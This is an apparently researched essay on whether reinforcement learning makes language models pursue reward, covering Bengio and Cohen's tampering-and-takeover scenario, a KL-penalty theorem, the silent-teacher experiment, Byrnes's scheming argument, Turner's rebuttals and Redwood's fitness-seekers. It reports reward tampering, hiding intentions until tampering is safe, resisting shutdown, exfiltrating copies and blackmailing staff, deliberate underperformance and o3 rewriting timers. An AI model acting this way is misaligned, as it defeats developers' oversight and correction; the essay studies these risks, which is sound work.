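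The direct evidence that neural networks favor short programs is preliminary, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a proof that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. They also cite experiments in which researchers trained networks on the output of random programs to approximate Solomonoff induction. But a narrow network is not the same as a short program, and they leave open whether the bias extends to short programs in general.

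Even a perfect approximation would only be a predictor. AIXI tampers because of its rule for choosing actions, and a model can predict text extremely well without having such a rule. If language models acquire one, it presumably comes from reinforcement learning.

### Tampering as the rational choice

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe how a trained agent might come to aim at its reward. They start with the example of a trainer who teaches a grizzly cub to do tricks by giving it fish. The adult bear is strong enough to take the fish from the trainer's hands, and once it realises this, it has little reason to do the tricks.

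An AI system's reward is a number in computer memory. Suppose an agent has learned to satisfy many kinds of request, and a high number appeared in the same memory location each time it succeeded. A simple agent may only associate reward with doing what people ask. An agent that understands reinforcement learning and how its own training works can see that the high number appeared with every success. Bengio and colleagues think it would be justified in concluding that it only needs to change the number to perform perfectly at every future task. It could then get the maximum reward at every step, even when it couldn't satisfy the request.

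In Cohen's 2022 argument, the agent learned where its reward came from by holding a piece of paper in front of a camera. The agent that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 doesn't need such an experiment. It may never have had a chance to tamper during training, when people were watching closely, and may reinterpret its old rewards only later. Bengio and colleagues accept that this reinterpretation requires a deep understanding of computing and machine learning, but they point out that AI companies are deliberately trying to give their models the skills of an AI researcher.

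They call tampering a "uniquely rational solution" for an agent "that takes reward maximization seriously". They also class it as goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the one its designers intended. These descriptions are compatible because the agent has understood its reward correctly but misunderstood what its designers wanted.

In this argument, people who noticed the agent tampering could switch it off, so it has reason to wait until it has a workable plan to stop them. Until then it needs to stay running, gain power and hide its intentions, so even the possibility of tampering later gives it reasons for self-preservation and deception now. It might do its tasks well only to avoid suspicion. Bengio and colleagues present the takeover as a speculative scenario and grant that current AI probably cannot overpower humanity.

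This makes the prediction hard to test, because an agent waiting to tamper behaves like an honest one until tampering becomes safe. The argument also applies only to an agent that cares about reward far in the future. Bengio and colleagues assume such an agent when they describe training as maximizing the sum of rewards from now until the end of time. Outcome-based training scores individual attempts, and an agent that cared only about its current attempt could still gain by editing a test file, but not by preparing for years.

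### Why a penalty for straying may not restrain the agent

The penalty for diverging from a reference model is a safeguard that language models have and AIXI lacks. The reference here is a base model trained only to predict human text. If humans would never seize control of a reward signal, a model that has to stay close to human behaviour shouldn't either.

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

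KL(π ‖ β) = Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a) / β(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the trained agent takes action a, and β(a) is the probability that the base model gives it. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat. An agent that always does something the base model would do once in 22,000 times pays about 10 nats. Something the base model would never do costs an infinite amount.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024; published in 2025 by a conference on uncertainty in AI) that this protection weakens when the base model only imitates the people the designers trust. Training makes the model assign a reasonable probability to whatever those people do, but it doesn't ensure that the model rules out what they would never do.

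1. A careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation gives some probability to actions its human models would never take, because it doesn't know enough to exclude them.
2. A reward-maximizing agent can pick out one of those actions and take it every time. The penalty measures only how surprised the imitator would be.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can specify them. It searches for the plan with the most reward and carries it out.
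4. An imitator that prefers short programs is especially reluctant to exclude simple behaviour.

The proof uses Solomonoff induction as the imitator. Choose any event E that has never happened so far. Now take any program in the imitator's mixture and add an instruction: after E happens, stop imitating people and follow a nearly optimal plan for reward. The extra instruction adds at most

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d

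bits to the program. Here K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, U is what the agent maximizes (the sum of its rewards), u is a number that specifies when a plan is good enough to end the search, and d is a small constant for the remaining code.

A program that is Δ bits longer has at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no evidence can distinguish them. When E first occurs, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief is therefore on programs that start maximizing reward at that point. An agent that does the same diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits over the rest of its life. If Δ were 20, an invented figure, that total would be about 14 nats.

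More data about human behaviour barely helps. Once a simple event appears in the data, it is no longer unprecedented, so E has to be more complicated, but there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. For example, "the step counter has reached a trillion" takes few words to describe and is unprecedented when it happens. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

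To get from here to reward tampering, they assume that taking control of the reward is the only way to get nearly maximal reward permanently, and that the agent is clever enough to see how. Such an agent could imitate people faithfully until something simple and new happened, and only then depart from imitation as far as the penalty allowed. The theorem shows that the penalty doesn't rule out this policy. It doesn't show whether an actual training run would find it, since the agent in the theorem is an ideal optimizer.

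### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral, which also served as the base model for the penalty. A separate program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (word fragments), and the agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

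The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then sent empty replies, which count as neutral and earn 0.5 each. These agents also removed the blank lines between turns, which made room for more replies and so more reward. They used most of their budget on the first few silences. Once silence was an established pattern in the conversation, Mixtral itself predicted more of it, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agents with 10 nats did the same less completely.

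Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent differed more from human behaviour than the penalty indicated. When they doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget the same, silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. A second language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

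The experiment supports the claims that an imitator leaves simple, inhuman behaviour possible and that an agent can exploit this. It does not test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward. The scoring program also worked as built, so the silence is specification gaming, not tampering. The sample is small, with three agents at 20 nats and three at 10, after the researchers discarded a fourth that had learned too little.

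Their proposed remedy applies Cohen's pessimism to imitation. For each action, the imitator considers a set of plausible models of the human and uses the lowest probability any of them gives. If the correct model is in the set, an action the human would never take gets a probability of zero, so no budget allows the agent to take it. Where the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. The principle becomes "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Like Cohen's earlier pessimistic agent, the imitator has no efficient version yet and would hold back from useful new ideas.

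### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, reaches a similar conclusion without using AIXI. He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Unit tests and human ratings both qualify. He thinks human social instincts work differently, because the brain's reward system partly responds to what a person is thinking.

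A behaviorist reward function can punish a lie only if something detects it, so trying to punish all lies produces the same rewards as punishing only the lies that get caught. Over a long enough training run, following the rule "don't lie" sometimes lowers the agent's reward, while following "don't lie unless you can get away with it" does not. The update formula for outcome-based training gives an undetected lie in a successful attempt the same positive multiplier as the honest work around it. Byrnes expects the agent to end up motivated to avoid getting caught.

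One response is to set traps, giving the agent fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing it for taking them, but Byrnes thinks this teaches the agent which opportunities are fake. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes will still leave when the guards are gone and the front door is open. Another response is that always following the rules is a simpler policy than following them with an exception. But learning systems already handle exceptions well. For example, a game-playing program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

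From there Byrnes argues that a capable agent would want to send a copy of itself out of the laboratory to gather money and computing power, because the copy could help with nearly anything. If the agent wants maximum reward, the copy can blackmail the staff into granting it. If the agent instead wants to write a great scientific paper, the copy can run experiments and hire ghostwriters. Byrnes expects the agent would care about impressing its graders, but his argument doesn't depend on that. This is the main difference from Bengio and colleagues, whose agent tampers because it wants reward.

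His argument is about "brain-like AGI", which nobody has invented yet. It would have a learned model of the world, a component that selects actions, and another that learns to judge how well things are going. With these it could devise a new plan that works on the first try. He thinks the argument also covers future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which he says is not true of today's models.

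He regards the older training on human preferences as too weak to produce such an agent. Pushed too far, it produces harmless nonsense, such as a model that writes "bean" over and over. He is more worried about training on verifiable results, since models trained that way have often lied and cheated. He thinks the short-sighted rewards in this training and the good behaviour that models learn in pretraining limit the damage for now, but that both limits could weaken as developers push the training further. He concedes that his basic argument is "not airtight", because reinforcement learning generally doesn't find the policy with the highest possible reward.

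### From "trained on reward" to "plans for reward"

That concession applies to more than Byrnes's argument. Bengio and colleagues describe training as a search for the policy that maximizes expected reward, and they hold that the trained agent keeps trying to maximize it. When their agent works out what the memory location is for, they already call it a "smart reward-motivated agent". The optimizer in the KL theorem maximizes reward by definition. Byrnes assumes less, but his agent must still turn a history of rewards into motives and then plan ahead to satisfy them.

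A history of high reward does not establish any of this by itself. If tampering was impossible throughout training, the rewards could not distinguish a policy that would tamper from one that would not, and what the model does when an opportunity appears depends on how it generalizes. If tampering was possible and increased reward, training reinforced it directly, but the model could have learned it as a habit, without planning to get reward.

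The best argument for the missing step is probably simplicity. A model trained on thousands of different tasks could learn a separate set of habits for each, or it could learn one much shorter rule, which is to find out what earns reward and do that. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that networks favour short programs. If so, networks might generalize towards this rule even if nobody rewarded tampering. This is close to the part of the KL argument that the Mixtral experiment did not test.

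Solomonoff induction favors short programs, however slow they are. The rule "find the plan with the most reward" takes one line to write but may take an astronomical number of steps to run. A language model has limited computation for each token it writes, so a large collection of habits may suit it better than a general search.

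## The case that they still do not apply

A model that runs on a large collection of habits could earn plenty of reward without planning to get it. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) rejects the comparison between such a model and a person who already wants money. He says the model doesn't start out wanting reward and that reward only changes it. A second objection, independent of the first and made in reply to AIXI Labs, concerns developers, who use reward to tell a system what they want.

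### What reward does to the agent

Turner illustrated his view in a 2022 essay with the example of eating pizza. When someone out with friends takes a bite, the taste releases reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, perhaps that it would be fun to see friends or that the pizza shop is nearby. None of these thoughts is about reward, so strengthening them doesn't make the person care about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same process would strengthen that thought, and after enough pizzas the person might eat mainly for the reward.

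Turner then imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever an agent puts trash in a can. The button triggers an update that strengthens whatever the agent was just doing. Turner questions the old theory's prediction that the agent will seize the button once it works out what the button does. Training has strengthened the agent's ways of getting trash into cans, and pressing the button itself would make it care more about pressing buttons and less about trash. An agent that cares about trash and can foresee this would leave the button alone.

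This agent resembles the one Everitt and colleagues designed to judge every plan by its current reward function, but Turner expects it to arise from training rather than by design. It also has a similar drawback. Turner relays researcher Quintin Pope's remark that the agent would probably still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. An agent with no interest in reward can therefore still have a reason to tamper with it.

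The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. AIXI is one, and Turner accepts that it would kill its users and take control of its reward. But he knows of no real training method that has AIXI as its limit. His argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which include the update formula for outcome-based training. For other methods, he suspects the answer depends on how much of the agent's computation goes into searching through plans as it acts.

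### An act the model has never tried

The update formula compares each attempt only with the model's other attempts at the same problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives the objective for GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, as a sum over those attempts. The sum doesn't include outputs the model didn't produce, however much reward they would have earned.

A constructed example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model either works honestly, earning 0.6 on average, or tampers, earning 1. Training adjusts one number for each option, which sets how likely the model is to choose it. The average push towards tampering is then

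π · (1 − V),

where π is the present probability of tampering and V is the average reward over everything the model does. If π is 0, the push is 0. If π is 1 in 100,000, the push is about 0.000004. At π = 0.1 it is 0.036, which is 9,000 times stronger. AIXI would compare the two options by their expected reward whether or not it had ever tampered.

A real network uses the same weights for many behaviours rather than storing a separate number for each act. Each update draws only on attempts the model made, but strengthening one attempt can also make similar, untried acts more likely. For example, a model that has earned reward by editing a test file may become more likely to edit a score file it has never seen.

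Some textbook theorems guarantee that an agent ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that their conditions don't hold in the real world. The theorems require the agent to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. If the conditions did hold, he says, a large enough reward for taking cocaine on the other side of the planet would eventually lead the agent to go there.

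He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-maximizers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. And if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. This is a good reply when reward and the intended task always go together. It is weaker in coding environments where a model can edit the tests, because an agent that cares about its score can earn more reward than one that cares about the code.

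Other critics dispute the premise about algorithms. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This could happen through learning to learn, for example, where a simple algorithm that only strengthens past behaviour might, over enough training, produce a network that itself predicts rewards and plans for them. The update formula alone therefore does not rule out trained models that aim at reward.

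### A million episodes

Turner's 2022 argument also relied on agents not happening upon tampering while they explored. That depends partly on how much they train. Suppose a model tampers in one episode out of 100,000, independently each time. The chance that it does so at least once in n episodes is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

| Episodes | Chance of at least one act of tampering |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1% |
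| 100,000 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% |

The researchers would probably never see the act in a small experiment. In a run of a million episodes, they should expect about ten instances, and each one that raises the score makes the next more likely.

How much more likely tampering becomes depends on how the model's other attempts turned out. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and one tampers successfully. If four of the seven honest attempts pass, the average score is 0.625 and the tampering attempt gets a multiplier of +0.375. If all seven fail, the average is 0.125 and the multiplier is +0.875. The push towards tampering is therefore strongest on problems the model can't solve honestly.

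The calculation assumes a fixed probability of tampering, but training might make tampering rarer before it is ever rewarded, by strengthening honest habits that replace it. And if the score is stored on a machine the model cannot reach, the probability of successfully tampering with it is zero, however many episodes are run. In 2022, Turner advised keeping the reward button away from the agent until the agent can model what pressing it would do.

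None of this shows why the model tampers. A model that was rewarded after editing a test may have reasoned that the expected output was a mistake, that the user wanted to see passing tests, or that the grader reads that file. Training strengthens whichever reasoning the model used, and all three lead to the same edit until circumstances change. If the developers start grading with a clean copy of the tests and tell the model so, a model that edits files to raise its grade has no reason to continue, while one that believes the test is mistaken still does. More episodes make it more likely that tampering will appear and that training will strengthen it, but they don't turn the habit into a plan to get reward.

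Most models stop learning when their developers release them. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, an essay that discusses Turner's thesis, points out that this separates learning from feedback and choosing actions, because the released model only acts. A continual learner does both at once, so deployment gives it more episodes in which tampering could appear and grow. AIXI Labs makes its convergence claim about continual learners. Turner's appeal to what an agent is unlikely to try gets weaker the longer such a learner runs.

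### Rewards with no information in them

If reward mainly strengthens what a model already does, training with a reward unrelated to the task might still improve the model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers by coin flip raised it by 21.4 points.

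In the June 2025 version of the paper, training on labels that Shao and colleagues had chosen because they were wrong still added 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the right format added 13.8. When the reward was always 0, the model didn't change. The update formula predicts this, since no attempt is then better or worse than average.

The paper's first version left the mechanism to future work. The February 2026 revision attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far a round of updates can move the probability of each word fragment. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes should cancel out. For a fragment with probability 0.1, the limits are 0.12 and 0.08, and the pushes roughly cancel. For a fragment with probability 0.9, the limits are 1.08 and 0.72. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping can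 only restrict the downward pushes. Likely fragments therefore become more likely, and training strengthens what the model was already inclined to write.

In this model, one such inclination was to write out its reasoning as Python code without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, so the increased use of code can explain only part of the improvement. At those accuracies, going from 65% to 90% code would raise the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, about 8 of the 21 points gained. Even if every answer used code, the score would be only 60.9%. The answers must also have become more accurate for some other reason.

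This supports Turner's account of what reward does. A coin-flip reward gives the model nothing to maximize, yet training with it changed the model's behaviour a great deal. A higher score after reinforcement learning is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to pursue reward. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with meaningless rewards as a control, to show how much of an improvement comes from the model's existing habits.

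However, the same rewards mostly failed on models from the Llama and OLMo families, and the OLMo models improved significantly only when the reward tracked correct answers. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, accurate rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that training draws out existing abilities, but they limit this suggestion to the amounts of computing used in open research, which may be far below what the largest developers use.

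Researchers also disagree about what the random rewards elicited. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this area to data contamination, meaning that models had already seen the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that the training activates shortcuts to memorized answers, and tries to locate the parts of the network responsible. By contrast, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) offers a model of how such rewards could help even without contamination. It finds that clipping makes the outputs more predictable, but that greater predictability alone doesn't improve performance.

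None of these experiments gave a model access to its grader. Even if their results carry over to agentic coding, they don't imply that tampering is less likely in general, because the behavior that training brings out depends on the tendencies the model already had. Training could strengthen a tendency to cut corners as easily as a tendency to write Python.

### What Turner has conceded

In 2022 Turner argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if it started to do so early in training, before other goals had formed. An agent at that stage wouldn't know what reward was, just as children come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. He noted then that he hadn't analysed the effect of pretraining, and he no longer endorses the argument. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins,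 so it may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen.

This is one reason he gives in his 2025 defence of the essay for considering reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Another is that models may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward. A model that comes to see itself as a smart AI might then do the same. He also now thinks it is easier than he had believed for developers to give a model whatever priorities they choose. They could tell it to prioritise reward, or train it to.

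TurnTrout still denies that reinforcement learning produces reward optimizers by definition, and he criticises Yoshua Bengio for claiming that it does. He also maintains that models haven't become reward optimizers in practice, and that what people call reward hacking is nearly all specification gaming. When OpenAI published examples of its models cheating, he replied that the models were optimizing for things like passing the tests, which he doesn't count as optimizing for reward. He also cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which a model hardly ever altered its own reward function.

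Turner's claim about specification gaming is hard to apply to o3 overwriting the timer, which counts as tampering because the timer is part of the reward process. Turner could reply that o3 was only optimizing for a low running time, but he also says that nobody can reliably test why a model did something. Even a model that writes about getting a high reward might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating training text about AIs, or treating reward as a means to something else. This uncertainty weakens Turner's claim that models don't pursue reward as much as it weakens claims that they already do.

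Turner has made two predictions that could settle part of this. The first is that nobody will publish a result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning meets all of these conditions:

- **Choice.** Offered either a higher reward without the finished task or the finished task without the higher reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
- **Origin.** The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or from examples of doing so.
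- **Method.** The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Specification gaming doesn't count.

The result must appear in a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication. The second prediction is that, even if such a result appears, nobody will show that the behaviour arose independently of what models read about AI. Researchers could disprove this by repeating the result with a model that had never read about AI, by showing that the behaviour persists after they remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AIs, or by credibly tracing it to reinforcement learning alone.

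Neither prediction appears to have failed by October 2026. METR tested o3 with a method fairly close to what testing these predictions would require, but did not offer it a choice between reward and a finished task. Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader address that choice more directly.

The conditions for refuting Turner's first prediction are also strict. The prediction would still stand if a model tampered with its grader in half of all cases, though that would be a serious problem for its developers. It would also stand if a model cared only about reward but earned it through excellent work whenever tampering looked risky. Bengio and colleagues fear this kind of patient agent, so a correct prediction in that case would give them little reassurance.

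### Reward as a message from the developer

The commenter who disputed AIXI Labs' convergence claim separated two versions of it. The mathematical version is that somebody could define a series of ever better agents that approaches AIXI, which the commenter finds plausible. The other version is that the systems companies build with popular methods will approach AIXI as they improve. The commenter sees little reason to believe this, because those systems solve a different problem. AIXI's problem is to collect as much reward as possible, whereas developers want a system to do something useful and use reward as a signal of what that is.

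On this view, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's 2022 argument proves less than it seems to. Their magic box removes any difficulty in judging how good the world is, but the commenter thinks they simplified the wrong thing. Their agent ignores what the developers meant by the number the box reports, so making that number perfectly accurate doesn't help. Such an agent's tampering is unsurprising, because nothing in its problem requires the reward to communicate anything.

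The commenter thinks the real problem is closer to an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes this as a two-player game in which a user and an assistant share a goal that the assistant cannot observe and has to infer from what the user does. A high score would then be useful to the assistant only as evidence of what the user wants, and a forged score would provide no such evidence.

The 2022 paper argues that a similar failure occurs in assistance games. The assistant learns about the user only through its own hardware, so it can form hypotheses in which the user's goal refers to what the hardware records, much as Cohen's agent formed the hypothesis that its reward depended on the camera. The commenter objects that the paper assumes a very powerful learner but gives the human only the crudest way of communicating with it. The commenter also objects that the paper ranks the assistant's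 hypotheses by a rough analogy with AIXI, which isn't a solution to an assistance game. The commenter adds that people know they perceive the world only through their senses, yet they still learn what others want.

An example with invented numbers shows how informative the first complaint can be. Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to want a faster function or a low reading on the timer. Good scores after honest work fit both hypotheses equally well, so the odds stay even no matter how many scores the assistant sees. Then the user writes that the assistant should leave the timer alone. If someone who wants a faster function is 50 times more likely to write this than someone who wants a low reading, the odds become 50 to 1 in favor of the faster function.

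But the 2022 argument can be defended. A third hypothesis, that the user wants the assistant's memory to contain a low reading and a friendly message, also fits her sentence. More communication makes such hypotheses more complicated without refuting them, as Cohen said of the button that cancels a reward. Everitt and Hutter met the same problem with utility functions that favour self-delusion. Treating reward as a message doesn't rule out these hypotheses, so the assistant has to assign them a low probability from the start.

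This makes the commenter's second complaint more important than the first. An assistant that weighs hypotheses by program length might take the hypothesis about memory seriously, but a language model starts from human writing, in which people who ask for faster code nearly always want faster code. The commenter suggests that pretraining may make it relatively easy to predict how a model will generalize from its rewards. That hope is reasonable, and the human comparison gives it some support. But people may learn what others want partly through social instincts, which Byrnes thinks depend on a kind of reward that current training lacks.

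The objection also fits poorly with how developers train models now. In an assistance game, the acting program must track its uncertainty about what the user wants. Outcome-based training doesn't require this, and it reinforces a hard-coded answer that passes as much as it reinforces a sound one. Developers also can't easily switch to real assistance games. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier work had tried only simple settings, because the assistant must solve very hard decision problems and needs an accurate model of how people behave. The paper's own test was a Minecraft building task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which is still far from the work of a coding agent.

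The commenter's best point may be about incentives. Developers settled on pretraining followed by short episodes because this lets them communicate what they want fairly well, and they will move to longer episodes or continual learning only if they can still do so. This incentive should stop them from building anything that openly ignores their wishes, but it does less to stop cheating that they fail to notice or are willing to tolerate. For example, OpenAI released o3 even though it sometimes rewrote timers.

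AIXI Labs and the commenter disagree less than their dispute suggests. Both treat reward as communication, since AIXI Labs mainly asks how to teach an agent without the agent corrupting the teaching. In the same discussion, AIXI Labs said it would, if anything, advise against training language models to be more like AIXI. The commenter would like to see a series of agents, starting from something like today's short episodes, each better than the last at working out what people want, until one no longer responds to the signal as AIXI would.

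## A middle view: training selects for agents that care about scoring well

An agent could come to care about its score because caring about it worked in training. This view falls between treating the agent as a reward maximizer by definition and treating it as merely shaped by reward. Redwood Research, a group that studies risks from misaligned AI, has developed this view in the most detail. Its *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term "fitness-seekers" for agents that aim at reward, at reinforcement or at being selected for deployment.

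### Many motives, one score

The view rests on what Redwood calls the behavioural selection model, a theory about training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* presents it as a causal diagram. The diagrams of Everitt and colleagues trace paths from an agent's action to its reward, and this one continues past the reward to the change in the network and the behaviour of the deployed system. It starts from a "cognitive pattern", whatever part of the AI's processing chose the action. A pattern is most likely to drive behaviour after release if its actions in training do the most to preserve it.

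Suppose a model edits a test file because its code keeps failing. It might want a high score, want developers to release it, or want power later on, or it might just edit tests whenever they fail. The update formula gives all four possibilities the same multiplier, so training can't favour one over another. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* similarly criticises research on AI personas. It suggests examining the network's internals or changing the situation so that the competing motives lead to different behaviour.

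Redwood sorts the motives that score best into three families. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward. Schemers want selection only as a means to some long-term goal. Kludges are bundles of narrower habits that together happen to score well.

This view is compatible with Turner's point about evolution. Selection once favoured craving status, wanting children and loving puzzles, and people with these different motives now lead very different lives.

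When several motives fit equally well, Redwood appeals to simplicity to decide between them. Training can reinforce a single goal in every task, but it reinforces a habit only where the habit is useful. This favours fitness-seekers and schemers over bundles of habits. But a schemer also has to remember that the score is only a means, which it should abandon when something else serves its goal better. If it never uses that thought in training, it may lose the thought and come to want only the score.

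A language model may not have enough computational steps to plan for reward, which is a problem for the simplicity argument. Redwood Research answers that the agent can store most of its conclusions about what scores well instead of working them out each time. That is reasonable, but it makes the families harder to tell apart, because an agent that relies on stored conclusions looks like a bundle of habits until it meets a situation they don't cover.

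Alex Mallen, who developed the model at Redwood, also tentatively expects models to exploit most errors in the reward if outcome-based training uses more than 90% of training compute. He thinks this would favour reward-seeking, though developers might notice the errors and fix them.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a further reason to expect reward-seeking. Developers can correct a model driven by curiosity by training it on a task where following its curiosity scores badly, but no such task exists for a model that aims at the score itself. Carlsmith agrees with Turner, however, that the structure of reinforcement learning doesn't determine which goals a model ends up with.

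### What each kind of agent would do

An agent that can't get its code to pass might notice that it could overwrite the stored score that training will use. Whether it overwrites the score depends on its motive.

An agent that seeks reward on the episode overwrites the score. Redwood expects it to do this even if the tests still fail and the logs show a low reward, as long as the training system reads the altered number. The agent doesn't care about any other episode. If developers separately reward it for reporting flaws in its own work, the report counts as a new episode, and the agent has good reason to admit that it just cheated.

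Carlsmith notes that agents that care about scoring well could care about different parts of the reward process. For example, an agent that wants a favourable verdict from its grader may have no reason to forge a number in a database.

An agent that seeks return on the action is more selfish still. Return is the total reward that follows a given action:

G_t = r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + γ² · r_(t+2) + …

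Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end. If developers don't discount it, every action in the episode has the same return, and this agent behaves just like one that seeks reward on the episode.

A return-seeker and an agent that cares only about the final score can behave differently when developers also score individual actions. Suppose an early action could plant a script that later raises the final score from 0.6 to 1, and a reviewer takes off 0.5 for planting it. The return-seeker doesn't plant the script, because that action's return is 0.5, against 0.6 for honest work. The agent that cares only about the final score does plant it. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method built on this kind of review.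 A return-seeker would still overwrite the score in a single step if nobody marked that step down. Redwood thinks a return-seeker would be much less able to take over the world, since one action is rarely enough, but has little confidence in this because the agent might find ways to cooperate with itself across actions.

An agent that seeks influence through deployment wants the deployed model to keep its current way of thinking, and it would give up reward for this. If it expects developers to find the altered score and retrain it, it leaves the score alone, even if that means failing. If it were sure that nobody would notice, and a higher score would help it survive selection, it would tamper and hide the evidence.

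A schemer may behave exactly the same way, but for a goal well beyond the episode. Carlsmith borrows an example of a robot that wants to go to location B, but whose developers train it to go to A. The robot goes to A throughout training so that nobody changes its goal, then heads for B once it is free. A schemer would tamper if this brought it power at an acceptable risk. It might also score badly on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous skill from its testers.

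An agent might learn a bundle of habits, such as hard-coding answers and flattering users. It edits the test file because that has worked before, and it may never think of overwriting the score. It has no general reason to hide its actions, though it could have learned concealment as another habit. Redwood expects it to be worse than the other types at inventing entirely new ways to cheat.

All of these except the bundle of habits usually count as reward-seekers, whatever they want the reward for. This limits what an experiment on a model's beliefs about its grader can reveal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, whose authors ran such experiments, acknowledges that the results fit both agents that want reward for itself and agents that want it as a means to something else. The authors think current models are more like the first kind.

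Real agents would probably have a mix of these motives, as Redwood expects. A slight interest in long-term power would matter little when a large reward is on offer, but it could matter a great deal when an agent can sabotage a future model with almost no loss in score.

### Offering the agent its own reward

An honest test can distinguish some of these motives. Developers put a model in an isolated container, truthfully tell it that it controls its own weights and training process, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The test is meant to make revealing its aims the model's best option, whereas a trap relies on deceiving the model into thinking that misbehaviour is safe.

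Suppose taking control raises the reward from 0.6 to 1 but gives the developers a 90% chance of noticing and retraining the model afterwards. An agent that seeks reward on the episode takes control, because the reward is higher and the retraining falls outside the episode. An agent that seeks influence declines, because it would have only a 10% chance of surviving unchanged, and its chances are much better if it behaves. A schemer usually declines too, because the developers don't know what it wants and so can't easily offer it anything worth revealing itself for.

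Carlsmith thinks a positive result would be bad but useful news, because the developers would know what the agent wants. That would make it easier to predict the agent's behavior and to use it for tasks whose results they can check. A negative result is harder to interpret, because an aligned model, a schemer and an agent that doubts the offer could all refuse.

The agent has good reason to doubt the developers, who could interrupt it as soon as it reaches for the reward and then train it not to do so. If the agent wants its behaviour reinforced and the developers plan to train against whatever it does in the test, they haven't offered it what it wants. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them and control much of what the systems see. Redwood suggests that developers could build a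 reputation for honesty or train a model to believe them, but warns that both may fail.

An experiment with versions of OpenAI's o3 shows how difficult this is in practice. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes prompts in which a hint about the reward favoured an odd number and the instructions did not. A version from late in o3's capabilities training followed the hint more often than an earlier version or the released model. It sometimes did so even after the researchers told it that a human would read its reasoning if it broke the instructions. It often reasoned that this threat was a bluff.

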